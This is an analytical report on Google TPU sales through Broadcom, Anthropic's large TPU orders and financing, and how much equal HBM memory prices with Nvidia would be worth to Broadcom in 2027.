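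Google sells a whole system. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described it as hardware, networking and software assembled together (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google pays Broadcom or MediaTek for the chips inside and keeps the rest of the sale price.

Neither Broadcom nor Google has disclosed what Google receives when Broadcom sells TPUs directly to Anthropic. Broadcom probably couldn't make such a sale against Google's wishes, because Google owns the TPU's architecture and writes much of the software that runs on it.

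### Anthropic's orders

In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity starting up in 2026. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) repeated the figure of one million. Two months later Hock Tan revealed that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that had ordered $10 billion worth of TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He also said that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026. Tan described both as orders, so they are firmer than the plan to use up to a million chips.

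Patel, Xie and Nishball estimated in *TPUv7* that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the million TPUs from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip bought and $70,000 per chip rented. The rent is higher partly because it also covers several years of data center space, electricity and maintenance.

By 2026 Broadcom was describing Anthropic's purchases mainly in gigawatts, the power the finished installations will draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On the September earnings call, Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said that a one-gigawatt installation for Anthropic was under way and that the first $35 billion of its financing had closed in June (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Tan expected Anthropic to install about 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i chips in 2027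 and saw "line of sight" to another 10 gigawatts later (SiliconANGLE, *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, 2026). An investor blog post, TIKR's *google anthropic and openai just locked in broadcoms q3 earnings through 2028*, puts all 15 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 and says this could make Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer for custom chips.

These commitments vary in how firm they are. The first gigawatt has financing and is already being installed. The next five are Tan's forecast, which is probably based partly on orders, since Broadcom's AI bookings from all customers exceeded $30 billion in the quarter to early May, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). "Line of sight" is the least firm, and usually means business that a company expects but has not signed.

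Anthropic can't pay for all of this out of its current income, so Broadcom is helping to raise the money. Millward reported that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. If every gigawatt needed $35 billion of financing, 20 gigawatts would need $700 billion. Later gigawatts may need less, or the two AI companies may have more money of their own by then, but the plan still depends on lenders being willing to finance it for several years.

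Broadcom may also take on some of the lenders' risk. Tan said it was considering "residual value guarantees", which SiliconANGLE describes as contingent liabilities, or money Broadcom would owe only under certain conditions. Suppose a financing company buys $10 billion of TPUs, leases them to an AI developer for four years and expects them to be worth $3 billion at the end. If Broadcom has guaranteed that value and the TPUs turn out to be worth $1 billion, Broadcom pays the $2 billion difference. Such a sale counts as revenue when the chips ship, but Broadcom could still lose money on it years later.

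### Meta, Oracle and other customers

Meta uses TPUs to run AI models for its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, published in October 2026. The headline also calls this the first sale of TPUs to outside customers, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 orders. Meta and Google do not appear to have published the number of chips, the price or the delivery schedule, so it is unclear whether Meta is a large customer or is still testing the chips. A large order would not necessarily reduce Meta's purchases from Nvidia, because TPUs could instead replace some of Meta's own MTIA accelerators.

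Oracle plans to become the first Google rival to offer TPUs in its cloud, starting in 2027, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026). Google has a similar agreement with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure company, and sells TPUs through a joint venture with Blackstone. These deals could bring in many smaller customers, but no chip counts or prices are public.

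Kurian told investors in October that Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers. Customers start out using TPUs on Google's own cloud, so most are probably still renting them. Kurian expects many to buy systems later.

Google's TPU hardware business is at an early stage. In April Alphabet said that its cloud backlog, the value of contracted work not yet delivered, had nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion, partly because it now included TPU hardware. It expected to book only a small percentage of the hardware revenue in 2026 and nearly all the rest in 2027. Haranas reported that by the third quarter sales of TPU systems had become "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google Cloud's revenue had risen by about $15.5 billion in a year, to $30.7 billion, but Kurian said that its ordinary cloud platform still brought in the vast majority.

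Google also has to decide how many TPUs it can spare. On its July call, Alphabet's management said that TPUs go first to developing its own most advanced AI, and that it then balances its other needs against those of customers, according to a Chinese summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google was also using other companies' computing capacity, including SpaceX's, to serve large cloud customers in the short term, so it isn't selling TPUs because it has too many.

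### What Broadcom expects to sell

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on August 2, more than three times the figure a year earlier and 54 percent above the previous quarter. Broadcom (2026) forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter.

Tan's forecast of $115 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in November 2026, looks cautious. Revenue would reach about that total if it grew by 12 percent each quarter from a starting level of $21.7 billion a quarter, and it was growing much faster than that in 2026. The forecast for fiscal 2028 is twice as high, and meeting it would require growth to speed up again, to about 23 percent a quarter.

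Citi's $116 billion estimate for fiscal 2027 came two weeks before Broadcom gave its own figure. Broadcom had already told investors in June to expect more than $100 billion, according to MarketBeat's transcript, so Citi had some guidance to work from.

Tan told analysts that Broadcom would ship about $350 billion of AI chips over two years, and linked that sum to roughly 30 gigawatts of installations. That averages nearly $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts of TPUs would be worth about $58 billion, or half of Broadcom's expected AI revenue in fiscal 2027. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would add $15 billion, but OpenAI is buying its own chip, Jalapeno, not TPUs.

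The estimate is rough because customers may install some chips months after Broadcom ships them, the revenue includes networking equipment, and the price per gigawatt surely varies between customers. Still, it suggests that in 2027 Broadcom could earn more from TPUs for Anthropic than from TPUs for Google. If so, Broadcom's growth would come partly from TPUs used outside Google, as predicted in the October reports. Anthropic would not necessarily be using more TPUs than Google, which also gets them from MediaTek and has years of older ones in service.

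The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Google's revenue from direct TPU sales to reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to 정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. The 2027 figure averages $21 billion a quarter, about two-thirds of Google Cloud's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would be a steep rise for a business that barely existed a year earlier, but the $462 billion backlog makes it possible. Alphabet expected to turn just over half of the backlog, or more than $230 billion, into revenue within two years, and some of that is TPU hardware.

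Adding Morgan Stanley's $84 billion to Broadcom's $115 billion would count many chips twice. If Broadcom sells Google a chip for $10,000 and Google resells it inside a system for $20,000, the two companies report a total of $30,000 in revenue from one chip. The overlap is harder to judge because 정 lists Anthropic as a main customer for Google's direct sales, while Tan describes it as a customer of Broadcom. Anthropic may be buying from both, or Morgan Stanley may be including TPUs that Broadcom sells.

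### Forecasts of how many TPUs will ship

The largest forecast is for more than 35 million TPUs "by 2028", up from about 4.3 million in 2026. It appears in Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*, a short investor note that does not name the forecaster. The note is also unclear about whether 35 million is the number for 2028 alone or the total up to then, which would imply far fewer TPUs per year.

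A figure of 35 million TPUs for one year is close to impossible. If each had 288 gigabytes of HBM, as the 8i does, they would need about 81 billion gigabits, while the whole industry sold roughly 31 billion in 2026. They would also need at least 35 gigawatts of power if a million chips draw a gigawatt or more, as Anthropic's 2025 announcement implies. Broadcom plans to ship about 30 gigawatts of chips to all its customers in two years.

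The 35 million figure is more plausible as a running total, but it still looks high. Subtracting the 4.3 million for 2026 leaves about 31 million for 2027 and 2028 together. At 288 gigabytes each, those TPUs would need an average of 35 billion gigabits of HBM a year, more than all the world's chip companies combined bought in 2026. HBM output is growing, but Nvidia will want much of the increase. The forecaster may also have counted processor dies, since one packaged TPU can contain two. Until someone identifies the original forecast, 35 million is a poor basis for estimating Broadcom's memory needs; gigawatts and revenue are better.

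### How far ahead Nvidia is

Nvidia's revenue was $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, including $51.2 billion from data centers. A year later, its quarterly revenue had more than doubled, to above $114 billion. If data centers still accounted for nine-tenths of that, they brought in more than $100 billion. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion in AI revenue for almost the same three months, about a fifth as much.

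Nvidia can remain much the bigger supplier even if TPUs sell in very large volume over the next two years. Broadcom's revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 averages $57.5 billion a quarter, around half of what Nvidia already takes in. Revenue understates the TPU's share of computing, because Google pays Broadcom a lower margin than Nvidia earns on its own products and because Broadcom's figures exclude MediaTek's TPUs. But Nvidia is still growing, and its $279 billion of long-term purchase commitments would make little sense if it expected its sales to fall.

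### Why a customer might choose one or the other

Software has long been one of Nvidia's main advantages. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that Meta created and that works well on Nvidia's GPUs. The most widely used programs for serving models on TPUs relied on JAX, Google's framework, so a company that wanted to switch to TPUs might have had to rewrite working code.

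Google has started to remove this obstacle. In October, according to Tom's Hardware, it announced versions of two such programs, SGLang and vLLM, that run PyTorch models on TPUs, usually without rewriting. Meta uses the SGLang version, which is good evidence that it can handle real traffic but weaker evidence that ordinary companies could run it successfully, since few have engineers who know PyTorch as well as Meta's do.

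Nvidia's chips are also much easier to get. Even Google rents them out, and Alphabet has told investors that offering both GPUs and TPUs is one of its strengths. A customer that builds on Nvidia's chips can move to another cloud company if prices rise. TPU customers will have little of that freedom until Oracle and others offer the chips in 2027, and they may not have much even then.

New products may widen the market. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) reports that on November 10 Google announced two more TPUs for 2027, the 8tx and the 8i Max. The French trade site LeMagIT considers them better suited to private data centers than to the cloud. Its article *Puces IA* (2026) says the additions include x86 processor cores, the type most company servers use, and support for encryption and longer model inputs. A bank that wants to keep confidential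 data on its own premises might care more about these features than about speed.

Nvidia and Broadcom are both helping customers pay. In August Nvidia presented a $500 billion financing plan with Goldman Sachs, Blackstone, Apollo, KKR, BlackRock and Brookfield, partly to attract start-ups, according to *Nvidia vs Broadcom* (Yang, 2026). Apollo and Blackstone are also backing Broadcom's customers. Nvidia's plan appears to be open to a wider range of buyers, while Broadcom's effort centers on Anthropic and OpenAI. That makes Nvidia the easier choice for a start-up with little cash, and leaves Broadcom more exposed if either AI company runs into trouble.

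The usual argument for TPUs is that they do more work for the money. 정 reported that Kurian cited a 2.7-fold improvement in performance per dollar for training and an 80 percent improvement for running models. These numbers probably compare Google's newest TPUs with its previous ones, since Haranas quotes Kurian making that comparison when he discusses price and performance. If so, they show that TPUs are improving quickly, but not that they beat Nvidia's chips. Tan told investors that the 8i matches or surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, but he sells the 8i, and his word "comparable" could refer to speed, cost or power use.

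Anthropic's decisions are more persuasive than either executive's claims. It was among the first companies to use Ironwood, and it now plans to install many times more TPUs than it first ordered, which would be unlikely if it had found them slow or hard to program. But Google has invested in Anthropic and Broadcom is helping to arrange its financing, so other buyers may not get such an attractive offer. Accelerators were also so scarce in 2026 that a large AI developer had reason to buy whatever it could get.

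### Limits that cheaper memory would not remove

Tan said in September that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than its forecast. Limited supply and doubt about whether customers could install the chips on time held the forecast down, and a lower price for HBM would do very little to ease either.

The package that holds a TPU and its memory needs a substrate, the layer that connects the package to the circuit board. Broadcom is short of substrates and expects a facility in Singapore to ease the shortage somewhat in fiscal 2027, according to Millward. Broadcom and Nvidia also depend on TSMC's advanced packaging. If Broadcom saved money on memory, it could offer more for packaging, but TSMC would still need time to build new lines.

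Shortages of other kinds of memory can also cause delays. Millward writes that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, but the shortage can hold up their installations. Millward is probably referring to the ordinary DRAM and storage in the surrounding servers, since Broadcom's finance chief has blamed the HBM in its accelerators for lower margins. A customer could receive every TPU it ordered and still be unable to use them for lack of server memory.

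The chips also need finished data centers to house them, and Tan named delays in completing the shells as one reason for caution. 박 reported in August that Citi also saw construction, power and permits as a bigger uncertainty than demand, and thought delays could push some spending into 2028. Google has the same problem in its own cloud, where it can turn its backlog into revenue only as new data centers open, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, most of it for AI.

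Selling TPUs instead of renting them out solves part of this problem for Google, because the buyer has to find the site and the electricity, but it doesn't increase the supply of either. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts for 2027 would take the output of about five large nuclear reactors, and Nvidia's customers are looking for sites at the same time. Where power is the limit, TPU sales would come at Nvidia's expense, because its GPUs couldn't use the power that goes to TPUs. Customers there would care more about how much computing each chip does per watt than about a 10 percent difference in the price of its memory.

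## What equal memory prices would be worth

If Broadcom would otherwise have paid Samsung 12.5 percent more than Nvidia does, equal prices would save it nearly $700 on each TPU 8i, or roughly $1.5 billion to $3 billion in 2027. The saving per chip is only about 3 percent of what a customer pays for a TPU in a finished rack. Google saves several times as much per chip by using HBM3E instead of HBM4. These figures are based on outside estimates, because neither Broadcom nor Samsung has published its prices or volumes.

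### The memory in each accelerator

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and eight places for stacks, according to Wccftech, so each stack holds 36 gigabytes. Eight stacks cost $4,800 at $600 each and $10,400 at $1,300 each. The lower total is close to the $4,943 per GPU in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*.

The $10,400 figure is a better guess for 2027 than the roughly $15,300 per GPU implied by a June forecast from the research firm Bernstein. Bernstein expected a price of $53 a gigabyte, as reported by Zafar (2026) in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. That is $6.60 per gigabit, well above the $3 to $5 that TrendForce forecast in October, when the price talks were nearly over.

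Google's TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of HBM3E and the 8i has 288, according to heise online. A sample report in a Google tutorial lists 192 gigabytes for the older Ironwood. The number of stacks has to be inferred. Six 36-gigabyte stacks would give the 8t its capacity, and each would supply 1,088 of the chip's 6,528 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, a normal speed for HBM3E. Ironwood probably has eight 24-gigabyte stacks, the size Samsung mainly supplied for TPUs in 2025.

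| Accelerator | Memory | Likely stacks | Cost at 2026 prices | Cost at 2027 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 8 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| TPU 8i | 288 GB HBM3E | 8 | $3,500 | $5,500 |
| TPU 8t | 216 GB HBM3E | 6 | $2,600 | $4,100 |
| Ironwood | 192 GB HBM3E | 8 | $2,300 | $3,700 |

The table assumes HBM3E costs $1.50 per gigabit in 2026 and $2.40 in 2027, the middle of TrendForce's forecast. Ironwood's true cost may be slightly higher because its shorter stacks cost more per gigabyte.

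In 2027 the memory in Google's 8i should cost about $4,900 less than the same capacity in a Rubin GPU. Digital Citizen puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at up to 22 terabytes a second, against 8.6 for the 8i. Each terabyte a second costs about $470 on Rubin and $640 on the 8i, so Rubin's HBM4 is better value for work limited by bandwidth, even after its price doubles.

Because the 8i uses HBM3E, the October agreement would not lower the chip's cost if it covers only HBM4. It would have to cover HBM3E as well to affect the cost of the TPUs that Broadcom will ship in the first part of 2027.

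Later TPUs may be different. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says the 8i Max will have twice the 8i's memory bandwidth, or about 17.2 terabytes a second, but doesn't give its memory capacity. Either sixteen HBM3E stacks or eight HBM4 stacks running at about 8.4 gigabits a second per connection could supply that bandwidth. Google also says the chip will double the 8i's computing power and on-chip memory and fit twice the silicon into a rack, which makes two joined 8i chips with sixteen HBM3E stacks seem more likely. The memory would cost between $10,000 and $11,000 either way. If it is HBM4, Broadcom could use a much slower grade than Nvidia does, so paying Nvidia's price would be a poor deal.

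Using shorter memory stacks would save Nvidia more than matching Nvidia's prices could save Broadcom. By September, Nvidia was reportedly moving Rubin Ultra to eight-chip stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). If a twelve-chip stack costs $1,300, the change would save $2,100 to $2,800 on every eight stacks. Closing a 12.5 percent price gap on the same stacks would save Broadcom less than $1,200. Nvidia's customers could lose some of Nvidia's saving, though, because they may need more GPUs to run a large model (Li, 2026, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*).

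### What a price gap is worth in a year

The yearly value of parity is:

price gap per stack × stacks per chip × chips per year

If the price gap is $100 per stack and four million chips use eight stacks each, equal prices would be worth $3.2 billion. Doubling any of these inputs doubles the result, so the input with the widest range of plausible values matters most.

The number of chips can be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Citi expected about $90 billion of Broadcom's fiscal 2027 AI revenue to come from Google and language-model companies. If all of that were TPU sales, a generous assumption, it would pay for 3.6 million TPUs at $25,000 each, the price implied by the *TPUv7* estimate of Anthropic's purchase. Broadcom receives nearly $12 billion per gigawatt, and a gigawatt probably holds no more than a million TPUs, so each chip should bring in at least about $12,000. At that lower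 price, the maximum is 7.5 million TPUs. If Samsung supplies 60 percent of the memory, its share is enough for 2.2 million to 4.5 million chips.

Hock Tan says Broadcom's TPU is the 8i, which has eight memory stacks, but Gizchina's *Google TPU Chips Reach Its 8th Generation* implies it is the 8t, which has six.

By Cantor's figures, Broadcom pays SK hynix $144 more per stack than Nvidia does. If Samsung had instead been giving Broadcom a 10 percent discount on $1,300 stacks, paying the same price as Nvidia would cost Broadcom an extra $130 per stack.

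| Input changed, with the others as in the example | Range | Yearly value to Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap per stack | −$130 to $144 | −$4.2 billion to $4.6 billion |
| Stacks per chip | 6 to 8 | $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion |
| Chips with Samsung memory | 2.2 million to 4.5 million | $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion |

The value of equal prices depends most, by far, on the gap between what Broadcom and Nvidia were paying, and it is not even certain that Broadcom was paying more. One reliable figure for what Broadcom paid Samsung before October would therefore improve the estimate more than a better forecast of TPU sales.

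Cantor's $144 is for HBM4. The same 12.5 percent on a $690 HBM3E stack is $86, or nearly $700 per 8i. Multiplying that by 2.2 million to 4.5 million chips gives the annual range of $1.5 billion to $3 billion cited at the start of this section.

Samsung would lose whatever Broadcom saved. Even $3.2 billion is little more than 1 percent of the operating profit Samsung was expected to make in 2026, so Samsung could easily afford the concession to keep an important customer.

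### How many chips the reported money would buy

If JPMorgan's estimate of memory's share of the July memorandum is right, Broadcom would spend at least $36 billion a year on Samsung memory. The number of chips this spending could supply depends heavily on the memory price.

| Price per stack | Stacks for $36 billion | Eight-stack chips |
|---|---|---|
| $1,300 (HBM4 in 2027) | 28 million | 3.5 million |
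| $690 (HBM3E in 2027) | 52 million | 6.5 million |
| $600 (HBM4 in 2026) | 60 million | 7.5 million |

Broadcom has other memory suppliers besides Samsung. If Samsung provides 60 percent of the memory, Broadcom could build 5.8 million chips at the highest of these prices and 12.5 million at the lowest.

But $36 billion is a five-year average. If purchases grow by 30 percent a year, they will be about $27 billion in 2027. With SK hynix and others supplying the remaining 40 percent, that is enough for 4.3 million chips if all the memory is HBM4, or 8 million if it is all HBM3E. The estimate from Broadcom's revenue was 3.6 million to 7.5 million. Both estimates are rough, but they use different figures and largely agree, so it is reasonable to expect between 4 million and 8 million Broadcom-made TPUs in 2027.

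The forecast of more than 35 million TPUs by 2028 is much less consistent with the memorandum. Even if that figure is a running total, about 31 million of the chips would have to be made in 2027 and 2028. With the same 30 percent growth, Broadcom would spend about $61 billion on Samsung memory in those two years. If all of that went on HBM3E for TPUs, and the price stayed at its 2027 level, Broadcom could make 18.5 million chips with memory from all its suppliers. If MediaTek's version made up a quarter of all TPUs, the total would still be only about 25 million, or 13 million with HBM4. Reaching 31 million would take far more memory than the memorandum suggests, or much less memory per chip.

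The forecast of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026 is easier to believe. Even if every one were an 8i, their memory would cost only about $15 billion. But the forecast conflicts with Castellano (2026), *Data Center AI Chips Could Change the Winners*, which calculates that doubling the number of custom chips and giving them more memory would raise HBM demand by about 20 percent. That implies custom chips now use less than a fifth of all HBM. Yet 4.3 million TPUs with 192 gigabytes each would use about 21 percent of the roughly 31 billion gigabits sold in 2026, before counting any of Amazon's or Meta's chips. Either the TPU forecast is somewhat high or Castellano's model understates how much memory custom chips use.

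### Memory in the price of a whole system

Morgan Stanley expects large cloud companies to pay about $55,000 for each Nvidia Rubin GPU and about $7.8 million for a rack of 72, according to Tom's Hardware. At $1,300 a stack, HBM would equal 19 percent of the GPU's price and just under 10 percent of the rack's. The share may be smaller still for a rack of the later Rubin Ultra. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts that rack's HBM4E at $1.5 million, or 7 percent of the rack's cost, an estimate made before the reported move to shorter stacks.

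TrendForce relayed an estimate that the parts in a Vera Rubin system cost $2.1 million. If that system is the rack that sells for $7.8 million, its gross margin is 73 percent. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, so the cost and price estimates are at least compatible.

Much of the memory in these racks is not HBM. Digital Citizen's breakdown of a Superchip, a board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, puts the board at $38,902 and its memory at $24,297, or 62 percent. Those figures seem to include the HBM for only one GPU, and adding the other's would raise the memory to about $29,200. The CPU's memory accounts for $19,355 of that, about twice as much as the HBM on both GPUs. This helps explain why Nvidia was considering halving the CPU's memory while leaving the HBM alone, as TrendForce reported. Memory was on track to reach 29 percent of the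 system's parts cost, and Nvidia wanted to bring it down to 20 percent.

No comparable breakdown of the 8i appears to be public. The $25,000 estimate for a TPU in a finished rack dates from 2025 and concerns Ironwood, but it gives a rough scale. The 8i's memory would be 22 percent of that price, and the $700 saving from equal memory prices would be about 3 percent. The saving would be 1 percent of the roughly $70,000 a company would pay to rent the chip from Google over several years.

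Equal memory prices would save more on a future TPU with eight HBM4 stacks, about $1,150 at Cantor's prices. That TPU would probably also sell for more, so the saving as a percentage of the selling price might not change much.

Nvidia could match a $700 price cut without much trouble. On a $55,000 GPU with the company's average margin, the cut would lower the margin from 74.8 percent to about 74.5 percent.

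### Who would keep the saving

What equal memory prices would be worth to Broadcom depends first on its contract with Google. If Broadcom has agreed a fixed price for each TPU, it keeps the whole $700 saving on each chip. If it passes memory on at cost, Google gets all of the saving. If it adds the 15 to 20 percent markup that Counterpoint Research estimates, Google's bill falls by about $800 per chip and Broadcom's profit falls by $100 to $140. In that case, equal prices would benefit Broadcom only if they led to more sales.

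If Broadcom kept a saving of $1.5 billion to $3 billion, the gross margin on its expected AI revenue for fiscal 2027 would rise by one to three percentage points. By comparison, the company's overall gross margin was due to fall by about five points in a year, partly because of memory.

Some of the saving could plausibly reach the companies that use TPUs. Google wants to sell more TPUs, and it has already taken over buying HBM for the MediaTek version, apparently to save money. Anthropic buys enough to negotiate hard with both companies, and a 3 percent discount on $58 billion of chips would save it $1.7 billion.

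The case against expecting a price cut is stronger in 2027, because accelerators are scarce. Tan says Broadcom could sell significantly more than it has forecast, and Google does not have enough TPUs to meet all of its own and its customers' needs. A seller with more demand than supply gains little by cutting its price when its costs fall. Buyers also compare the TPU with Nvidia's systems, which are becoming more expensive.

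Nvidia's recent experience suggests that higher memory costs reach customers more readily, though not immediately. streetsignal (2026), an investment newsletter, concluded from reported server price increases that the customer pays. Bernstein likewise expected Nvidia to pass on every dollar, according to Zafar. But Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, found that Nvidia was buying scarce memory well in advance and bearing the cost for several quarters before its price increases took effect. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that by November rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

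Nvidia's margin can fall even if customers eventually pay the whole increase in memory costs. Suppose a Rubin GPU sells for $55,000 at a 74.8 percent margin, and the cost of its HBM then rises by $5,600. If Nvidia raises the price by the same $5,600, it earns as many dollars per GPU as before, but its margin drops to about 68 percent. To keep the margin at 74.8 percent, it would have to raise the price by about $22,000.

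Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent on revenue of $130 billion next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that revenue, the drop from 74.8 percent would reduce the quarter's gross profit by about $4 billion. If memory explains most of the drop, the general rise in memory prices is hurting Nvidia far more than parity with Broadcom could.

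In 2027, equal prices would mainly change how Samsung, Broadcom and Google divide the profit. Customers would be more likely to benefit once accelerators became plentiful and sellers had to compete on price. But HBM would probably be cheaper by then, so the same percentage price gap would be worth fewer dollars per chip.
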